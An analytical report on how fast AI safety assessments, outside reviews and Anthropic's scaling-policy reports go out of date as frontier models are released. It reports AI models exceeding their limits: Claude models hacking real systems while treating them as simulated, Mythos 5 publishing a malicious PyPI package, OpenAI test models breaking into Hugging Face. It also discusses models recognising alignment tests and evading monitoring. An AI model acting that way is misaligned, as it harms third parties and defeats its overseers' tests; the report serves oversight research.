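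Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents behind this change on July 30, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

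At first, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It later edited the evidence at points in the transcript and reran Mythos 5 from there. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated.

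Anthropic wrote in the August report that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. It was right to raise the rating anyway, because the incidents had shown that its audits could miss serious misbehaviour, which weakened every conclusion that relied on them. The higher rating was still provisional because, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK institute's incident when it published the Risk Report.

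Developers then built tests from the incidents and ran them on models already in use. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI built a similar test after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. By then, Sol had been public for nearly two months. The new tests revealed a weakness in the older models, which gave customers a reason to move to the newer ones.

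### How months of use can strengthen a conclusion

Some safety conclusions have the least support on the day a model is released and gain support as people use it. For example, Anthropic considers its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker than its evidence for Mythos 5 in the August report, because its staff had used the newer model less.

Use after release can add a lot to the evidence from testing. If a model completes n independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. That limit is about 3% after 100 tests without a failure, and 100,000 conversations without a failure after release would lower it to about 0.003%. The lower limit holds only if the model and its configuration stay the same, future use resembles past use, and someone would notice a failure.

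Anthropic's first scan for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in the missed set. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so the incident record had been incomplete for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much stronger evidence that such incidents are rare than a few hundred tests before release could provide. But the transcripts came from many models, and largely from testing and training, so they can't show how often any one version fails for customers.

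If the pharmacies' staff have checked six months of Heron 2's conversation logs and found no dangerous advice about medicines, they have better evidence on that point in September than the March report gave them. They can't tell from the logs whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen, because the pharmacies' customers weren't testing for that.

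## Whether an assessment can finish before the model is replaced

The auditor would have to commission a new test to learn whether Heron could help someone grow a pathogen. Whether the testers can finish before the developer replaces the model depends mostly on the kind of assessment. Tests before release usually take one to three weeks, a small part of the time before most models are replaced. Outside reviews of a developer's whole safety argument have taken one to three months from start to publication, and some came out after the developer had released a successor.

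### How long outside testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists how long outside evaluators had with leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list includes only tests with a disclosed length, so the times may not be typical. The table compares some of these times with the number of days before the developer released a successor.

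| Model | Tester | Time for testing | Days from release to successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 1 week | 87 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week | 141 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 70 |
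| Claude Opus 4.6 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days | 77 |

The 22-day interval in the table is a special case because it runs from a programming model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to the next general-purpose model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 19, 2025, according to its *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).

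In every other row, the test took less than a quarter of the time before the successor arrived. The launch date limited these testers' time, rather than the next model's arrival. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. The GPT-5 test came closest. METR received access four weeks before release, gave OpenAI preliminary results after 22 days and worked on the evaluation for about three weeks.

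Publication can take longer than the testing. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations with dates. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reports came out the day each model was released. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet report needed about a week of work but came out 39 days after the model. METR published its evaluation of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, eight days after Anthropic released the next version.

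### What testers left out and which version they had

Apollo Research's work on Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a test that failed for lack of time. Apollo received one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, ten days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. For Opus 4.5, the US centre had one week, including at least two or three days of red teaming, which left little time to rerun a test that went wrong.

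Other gaps have more to do with scope. METR's GPT-5 report did not assess the model's alignment or risks from misuse, such as help with weapons. METR could evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks partly because it had already evaluated GPT-5 and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. It therefore mainly had to show that the new model was an incremental improvement. METR estimated the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

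Evaluators who start early often get an unfinished model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, the UK institute had an early version of Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. However, METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. To apply results from an earlier version to the released model, readers need to know what changed after the test, and developers seldom publish that.

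### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and Opus 4.7 on April 16. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6. It finished one review well before Opus 4.7 was released and the other afterward.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| METR begins its review of the sabotage report | February 11 | 6 |
| Anthropic starts using an early Mythos model internally | February 24 | 19 |
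| METR begins its review of the section on automated research | March 6 | 29 |
| METR publishes the sabotage review | March 12 | 35 |
| METR sends Anthropic its draft objections on automated research | March 25 | 48 |
| METR sends Anthropic a full draft | April 14 | 68 |
| Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 70 |
| METR completes the review of automated research | April 27 | 81 |
| METR publishes it | May 8 | 92 |

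METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the risk that Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. METR asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points and sent a first draft of the review after two weeks. Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from the second version of the review. METR (2026) published both versions halfway through the 70 days.

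METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly doubted the alignment tests, because Opus 4.6 may have recognised them as tests. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to establish that limit.

The same survey was central to the second case. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's automated tests of this ability were saturated, so it surveyed 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if everyone had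 picked it, the result would have been compatible with a 40% chance.

Five employees at first gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR called this miscounting a significant issue in its original review, but removed the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

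METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but considered the evidence in the report inadequate, and would likely have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own evaluations and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of science during months of public use. A review that ended on release day could not have used evidence from public use, so the delay made METR's conclusion better supported. The sabotage review also drew on public use, but only a few weeks of it.

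However, public use is weaker evidence here than for most products. A company that had automated part of its AI research would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it, and outsiders might not learn of it for months.

When the second review appeared, Anthropic's newest Opus model was Opus 4.7, which Epoch scored above Opus 4.6. The review excludes both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but it was still useful to customers who had pinned Opus 4.6. Anthropic received METR's objections on day 48 and a full draft on day 68, so it could use the findings before releasing Opus 4.7, while the public had to wait for the published review.

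A simple formula gives the number of days for which a published assessment describes the newest model in its line:

days left = release interval − days from release to start − days from start to publication

This is 70 − 6 − 29 = 35 for the sabotage review and 70 − 29 − 63 = −22 for the review of automated research. If testers start before release, the second term is negative, so subtracting it increases the result, which still can't exceed the full release interval.

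METR spent 52 of the 92 days before the second review came out working on it. The other 40 passed before the work began or while Anthropic checked the text for publication. If METR had started on release day, it could have published the review a week before Opus 4.7 came out.

### Reviews of later models

METR's later work on Anthropic took longer and covered models further behind the newest. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say it is based on the August 2026 report alone. The review came out on October 20, 97 days after the report's coverage date of July 15.

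METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of a much larger project. A small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team examined internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people.

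| METR's assessment | Days of work | Days from start to publication | Position relative to the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 21 | 29 | 35 days before Opus 4.7 |
| February report, automated research | 52 | 63 | 22 days after Opus 4.7 |
| Research speed at Anthropic | 78 | 85 | 4 days before Fable 5.2 |

During the last of these, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The releases disrupted METR's work much less than they would have disrupted a test of one model, because METR was estimating the company's rate of progress and each new model added a data point.

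In its review of the August report's section on automated research, METR (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called an overall speedup of more than a factor of two plausible.

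The public learned of METR's doubt on November 5, 113 days after the date in question. The spring review's lateness did little harm, because the review confirmed that an older model was safe enough. A late warning does more harm, because if the July models had crossed the threshold, everything Anthropic trained or released in the following 16 weeks probably had too.

### Laboratory trials and safety cases

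The slowest evidence comes from wet-lab trials, in which people try to carry out real biological procedures with or without a model's help. These trials can show whether a novice who gets good advice can also do the lab work, which multiple-choice tests can't. But Anthropic has said that stronger models came out before its wet-lab trials were finished.

Suppose Heron 2's developer starts such a trial on the day of release. It takes four weeks to recruit and screen volunteers, eight weeks for them to do the laboratory work, and four weeks to analyse the results. That makes 112 days, one day longer than the longest interval between two Opus releases. Adding staff would speed up recruitment and analysis, but not the laboratory work, which is limited by how fast cells grow.

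How useful the trial is after Heron 3 replaces Heron 2 depends on the result. If Heron 2 helped novices a great deal, Heron 3 probably can too, and the developer should plan its safeguards accordingly. If Heron 2 made no difference, the trial provides little evidence about a stronger successor. Wet-lab trials therefore provide better grounds for adding precautions than for removing them. A trial that finds no effect is still useful for checking the quicker tests. If Heron 2 scored well on a written test but didn't help anyone in the laboratory, the written test probably overestimates the danger.

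Timing also matters for safety cases, because someone independent should check the argument after the developer has written it. The closest thing to a full safety case for a leading model was Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated October 28, 2025, which was 159 days after the release of Opus 4, 84 days after Opus 4.1, and 27 days before Opus 4.5.

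Those dates support the view that developers can't produce safety cases at the current pace of releases, but Anthropic's next attempt counts against it. Six days after releasing Opus 4.6, the company had a sabotage report ready for METR, with eight risk pathways and four general claims. Anthropic had largely worked out the argument on the earlier models, which must have saved a lot of time.

The record suggests that a large developer can produce a structured argument for each major model within a few weeks. It is much more doubtful that it can also collect strong new evidence for each one, especially where the evidence has to come from people in laboratories. METR agreed with the overall conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic relied on the survey of employees, which was weak evidence, because it had no unsaturated test to use instead. The 186-page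 August Risk Report was published 30 days after its coverage date, and Opus 5 came out in between.

### Models in use before release

All the calculations so far start from the public release, which is too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that, before release, a developer's employees could misuse a model, the model could act against the company's interests, and thieves could steal its weights. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities earlier and forecasting them before training.

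Opus 4.6 shows how much the starting point matters. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* dates the first internal use of Mythos to February 24, so Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's strongest model in internal use for at most 19 days after its release. METR began reviewing the section on automated research ten days after Mythos entered internal use. Automated AI research would happen inside the company, with the best model available to staff, so the review already didn't cover the most relevant model when it began.

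The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models has persisted. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the models available to most Anthropic employees with the company's public models, day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the capability index. That lead equals about four months of progress at Epoch's long-run rate of 14 points a year, or about two months at twice that rate. Even two months is close to the typical interval between Opus releases.

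Internal models also tend to have fewer protections. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought missing safeguards and too little red teaming might have contributed to recent incidents, though he didn't name one. In July, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test.

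A capability test needs the safeguards off, so even before release, the testing period can be one of the most dangerous in a model's lifecycle. The developer has to check that the test environment is isolated before it knows what the model can do.

Developers have started to assess models at this stage. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has sections on unreleased models and on a review that takes place before internal use. It also covers Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Mythos 5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. Such reports still become outdated, but a new product doesn't immediately make them obsolete.

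The auditor can ignore most of this because the pharmacies' customers will never use an internal model, but a regulator who has to judge the developer needs to consider it.

### Earlier access for evaluators

Giving evaluators the model sooner is the most direct way to gain time. Charnock and colleagues found that existing arrangements range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults and rerun the tests, so they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or exaggerate one. Earlier access mainly burdens the developer, which has to assign staff to the evaluation and may have to delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would reduce the time spent negotiating terms, and that a developer could appoint one person to coordinate the work.

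A test lasting 20 business days takes 28 calendar days. If run on the final version of a model, it would take up 40% of a 70-day release cycle and two thirds of a 42-day cycle. The developer would have to hold back a finished model for four weeks while competitors released theirs. The developer could instead hand over an unfinished checkpoint, but then someone would have to confirm the important results on the final version.

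Deeper access also creates security risks. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or examine its classifiers learns things that would help an attacker, and one who works for several developers might accidentally pass on trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces and contracts can contain most of these risks. They propose basic access for minor updates and full access for large jumps in capability. That is sensible, but the developer needs a quick capability test to tell which kind of release it has, because the version number and the time since the last release are unreliable guides.

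Some questions would remain unanswered even with more time before launch. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether further training merely teaches models to evade monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. The 11-week project at Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to such access.

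### Automated tests

Automation has already shortened the time needed to run tasks and score answers, and a model can read transcripts far faster than people can. Automation helps less with the remaining work, as the timetable for the February report shows. Halving the 52 days of review would have moved publication up to day 66, four days before Opus 4.7 was released. Starting on release day would have saved slightly more time without reducing quality. With both changes, METR could have published on day 37.

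Automated reviewers also make mistakes that are hard to notice. Anthropic had a model scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. The scan failed to run on 4% of them, and people had to check that those looked no worse than the rest. METR recommends using several different models for important reviews, along with human checks, in case one model misses a problem or covers for another. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to read the agents' records after the July incidents "super, super unreliable".

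The fastest tests tend to saturate first. Anthropic turned to a survey of 16 people because its automated tests had saturated, and such a survey takes longer to interpret than a benchmark score. Automation is most useful for repeating established tests on every checkpoint, which frees human experts to work on claims that automated tests can't settle.

### Staged release

A developer can also give a new model to a small group first and to the public later. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it had kept from the public for four months by late June 2026. According to AI Futures Notes, the US government has also forced delays by placing export controls on Claude Fable and restricting the public release of GPT-5.6.

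METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 13 days before the model's delayed public release on July 9, so people could read about the risks before most customers could use it. Fable 5 was already public when Anthropic suspended customer access for 19 days. Outside researchers also lost access, so the suspension gave them no extra time to test.

Neither delay stopped work on the next model. Fable 5.1 arrived 84 days after Fable 5's launch, and customers could use Fable 5 for only 65 of those days. When a release is delayed but development continues, the assessment may be ready on the first day of public use, but it will describe the newest model for a shorter time.

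AI Futures Notes argues that if the greatest danger is an AI that helps to build its own successors, delaying public release does nothing to reduce it, because the danger arises during internal use. A long delay also means that the public, researchers and governments know less about what the best models can do, while only a few companies have access to them. The post tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows internal use and development.

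The post concedes that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, probably reduces that risk in the short term, and that competitors can use a released model to speed up their own research. It calls its judgment that the benefits of public release outweigh these dangers a guess, and it was written about models at the level of Mythos Preview. By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models at all, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026).

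Brinton proposes allowing developers to use only publicly released models for their internal research, so that outsiders could test whatever the company's researchers were using. However, the rule would give developers a strong reason to release models early, and a model that is safe enough under supervision in a laboratory might not be safe enough for use by millions of people. Developers would also lose the chance to learn about a model's alignment from supervised internal use before releasing it.

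For an ordinary product like Heron, staged release still makes sense. The developer could give Heron 3 to evaluators and a few business customers for four weeks and publish the results at general release. The pharmacies would know what they were switching to, and the delay would do them little harm as long as Heron 2 stayed in service.

### Slowing development

The remaining option is to build new models more slowly, so that each one is replaced later. In late July 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called on the US government to support joint action by several countries to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) counts 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Brinsa reports that in September Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI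 was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

The calls have not yet lengthened release intervals. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between the start of September and November 9. On November 5, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Gioino reports that OpenAI briefly paused training in September, for the second time in three months, after another escape from a test environment.

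The usual objection to slower releases is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and a country that does so may lose its lead, which is presumably why the letter calls for an international effort. Slower releases would also keep customers on models with known flaws for longer. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 was far more likely than its successor to take a severely harmful action, and a longer release interval would have kept it as the newest model for longer.

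How much developers would need to slow down depends on the assessment. If Anthropic had released the two Opus models 92 days apart instead of 70, METR's review of automated research would have come out on the day of the successor's release. Keeping the review current for another 92 days would have required an interval of about six months. A four-week test before release doesn't require slower development if the developer is willing to wait for the result.

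An agreement to slow down would also need someone to measure the pace of progress. This is harder than counting releases, because a company could release less often while its internal models improved as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. But the estimate from the capability index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

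*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report. Inspectors would need at least that much access to enforce a limit. Even with that access, a method this uncertain might detect a halt or a halving of the pace, but it could easily miss a company's failure to keep a promise to slow down by a quarter.

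## When an assessment has to be repeated

In earlier versions of the example, the developer loosened Heron 2's classifiers in May and released Heron 3 in June, and a university group raised Heron 2's laboratory score to 63% in August. Whether anyone had to repeat the March assessment before the auditor arrived in September depends on what triggers a repeat. Developers and lawmakers have used four triggers: a new release, a set gain in computing power or capability, the end of a fixed period, and an incident or new finding. The table treats each change separately and shows when each trigger would lead to a new assessment.

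| Change | Each release | Set gain | Every six months | Incident or finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser classifiers (May) | Never | Never | September | When someone reports harm |
| Heron 3 (June) | June | June, if the gain is large enough | September | Never |
| Better elicitation (August) | Never | Only if the developer retests Heron 2 | September | August |

Only reassessing after a fixed period catches all three, but it is slow. The pharmacies' customers would use the looser classifiers for four months before anyone tested them.

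If a developer assesses each model before release, it can still hold the model back. But this trigger misses changes to a model already in service, and models that the developer uses internally and never releases. Reassessing only after a set gain saves work on minor updates, but someone has to measure the gain first. Reassessing after an incident can be very quick once people know about the incident. However, Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its hacking incidents, and this trigger would not have prompted a reassessment during that time.

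### Computing power as a trigger

The first safety policies based the timing of repeat tests partly on growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023. It called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies needed the second condition because better fine-tuning, tools and prompts can make a model more capable with very little extra computing power.

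The time between tests under a compute trigger depends on how fast effective compute grows:

days between tests = 365 × log(trigger) / log(growth per year)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the fourfold increase that triggers a new test takes about 230 days. If progress doubled, so that two years' growth happened in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the trigger would come every 115 days. With ninefold growth and a release every 70 days, each model would have only about 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, so three releases could pass without a test.

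The original policy had a safeguard against a model becoming dangerous between tests. Each round was meant to show that the model would need at least a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the danger level. The next round would come after a fourfold increase, which should have left some margin. But Anthropic couldn't predict this buffer with confidence, and it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one area of risk to establish it. It dropped the sixfold figure in 2024.

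That was honest, but it removed the link between the size of the margin and the time until the next test. A sixfold margin would last about 298 days at ninefold annual growth but only 149 days at 81-fold growth, so a six-month interval would be short enough at the slower rate and too long at the faster one.

### Why Anthropic moved from three months to six

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and reported that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It said its teams used the delay to improve their elicitation. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, and clarified the ambiguous rule for measuring the interval. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month schedule had made teams prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

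A three-day overrun is too small to justify doubling the interval by itself. A better reason is that some of the evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Hurried tests therefore tend to underestimate a model's capabilities, although Anthropic believed a large underestimate was unlikely in this case.

But the longer interval now has to cover many more models. By Segreto's averages, the number of flagship models Anthropic released in six months rose from one or two in 2024 to about six in 2026.

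### The rules now in force

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The old policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped this commitment, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. In most cases, a new assessment now leads to a public account of the risk and of Anthropic's reasons for continuing.

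Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the new reports as a valuable gain in transparency, especially about internal models. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. It has separate schedules for four kinds of publication:

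| Publication | When it is due | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System card | With each new model release | The new release |
| Risk Report | Every three to six months | All public models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks |
| Extra analysis of a public model | When Anthropic deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those it has analysed publicly | That model |
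| Extra analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the risks significantly exceed those it has analysed publicly | That model |

A Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company started using such a model between two reports, the next report must also discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable.

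Each Risk Report has a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report has to be complete up to that date, and may mention later developments without covering them fully. Anthropic added this rule in July so that its staff wouldn't have to work very recent changes, such as a new release, into a long document at short notice. As a result, a report can be up to a month out of date when it is published.

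None of these rules requires an extra analysis after an incident or a safeguard failure. Anthropic has to track significant departures from the protections it has described, but generally reports them in the next Risk Report. The Next Web describes one such failure from the August report, in which Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapons filters. In the same report, the company lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

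Anthropic can publish sooner if it chooses, and it disclosed its first three hacking incidents two weeks before the August report. But a reader of the February report couldn't count on hearing promptly that one of its conclusions had failed.

### The 30-day target for outside reviewers

The policy also has a timetable for formal external review. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. It asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, so the comments should appear within 37 days of the board getting it.

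This is a request to the reviewers, so Anthropic would not break the policy if they took longer. The requested time may also be too short for thorough work, given that METR spent 52 days on one section of the February report.

Formal outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part is the research threshold, outside review will be compulsory for any heavily redacted report that covers the model concerned.

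### How the August 2026 report applied the rules

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, with a coverage date of July 15. The company used all of the 30 days permitted between the coverage date and publication, and nearly all of the six months permitted between reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi remarks that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems "like quite a while".

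The report covered the public models and two internal ones, Model 2 and the weaker Model 1. Anthropic described Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, the strongest model in the report, so it would not have had a system card. This is the clearest advantage of reporting by period, since outsiders would have learned nothing about Model 2 under a rule based on public releases.

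The Trust had not requested an external review of the report, though thezvi thinks it should next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway, and Jurkovic and colleagues published their misalignment review 67 days after the report came out. The review can't be judged against the 30-day target because the date they received the report isn't public.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In a formal review under version 3.4, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like.

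### The longest wait for a Risk Report

A public model that misses one coverage date has to wait for the next report. The longest possible wait is approximately:

longest wait = coverage lag + interval between reports

With a lag of 30 days and an interval of six months, the longest wait is about seven months. After August 14, 2026, the policy gave Anthropic until February 14, 2027 to publish another report. A model released on July 16, one day after the coverage date, could therefore go uncovered for 213 days. For Opus 5, released on July 24, the limit was 205 days. Opus 5.5 replaced it after 60 days, so Anthropic could comply with the policy without covering Opus 5 in a Risk Report until 145 days after its successor came out. If Anthropic published every three months, the longest wait would be about four months.

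The public has some information during the seven-month wait, because system cards come sooner. For example, Anthropic concluded in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had already assessed. The wait matters little for a release like that.

The wait for a new assessment matters more for conclusions about the company as a whole, such as how well it monitors its own agents or whether several models together have sped up its research. A system card for one model is a poor place to reassess these conclusions.

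For internal models, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an extra analysis, starting when it determines that a model poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no deadline for that decision, so a slow or mistaken judgment could delay the analysis indefinitely. A later Risk Report could at most show that the company had judged too slowly.

### Whether many small steps can avoid the trigger

The policy requires an extra analysis of a public model only if the model is significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed. A system card counts as public analysis, so each card can raise the capability level that the next model has to exceed before the policy requires another analysis.

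Suppose a developer treats a gain of 5 points on the ECI as significant. Its models improve by 14 points a year and it releases one every 25 days, so each gains about 1 point over the last. If every system card analyses the relevant risks, no release comes close to the 5-point trigger. Over the longest wait of 213 days, the developer would release eight models and their scores would rise by about 8 points, as much as Anthropic gained from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. A single release with that gain would have triggered an extra analysis.

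So a developer can avoid the trigger by taking many small steps, but this is a limited loophole because each step raises the level only if the developer publishes an analysis of that model's risks in its system card. If the first four system cards contained no such analysis, the fifth model would be 5 points above the last one analysed, and the developer would have to do a separate analysis.

The weakness is that those analyses may compare each new model only with the one before it. A developer could argue in one model's card that it is barely stronger than the model in the last Risk Report, and in the next card that the new model is barely stronger than that one. If this continues, the latest model could be much stronger than the one that received the full assessment, even though each comparison was correct. Anthropic avoided this problem with Opus 4.8 by comparing it with a stronger model.

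Measuring every new model against the last full assessment would solve this, because small capability gains would add up. Anthropic made a similar commitment when it released Opus 4.5. It said it would write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6. But after a year or so, nearly every new flagship would exceed a fixed baseline, and the rule would require a long report for each release. Resetting the baseline with each Risk Report, rather than with each system card, would avoid both problems.

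Anthropic also has to decide what counts as significant, because the policy gives no number. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, which is about a month's progress. But on a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2 could reasonably be considered a minor update on the first measure and a major one on the second.

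Axios reports that Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A rule that requires a new assessment when capabilities increase gets less reliable as those tests saturate.

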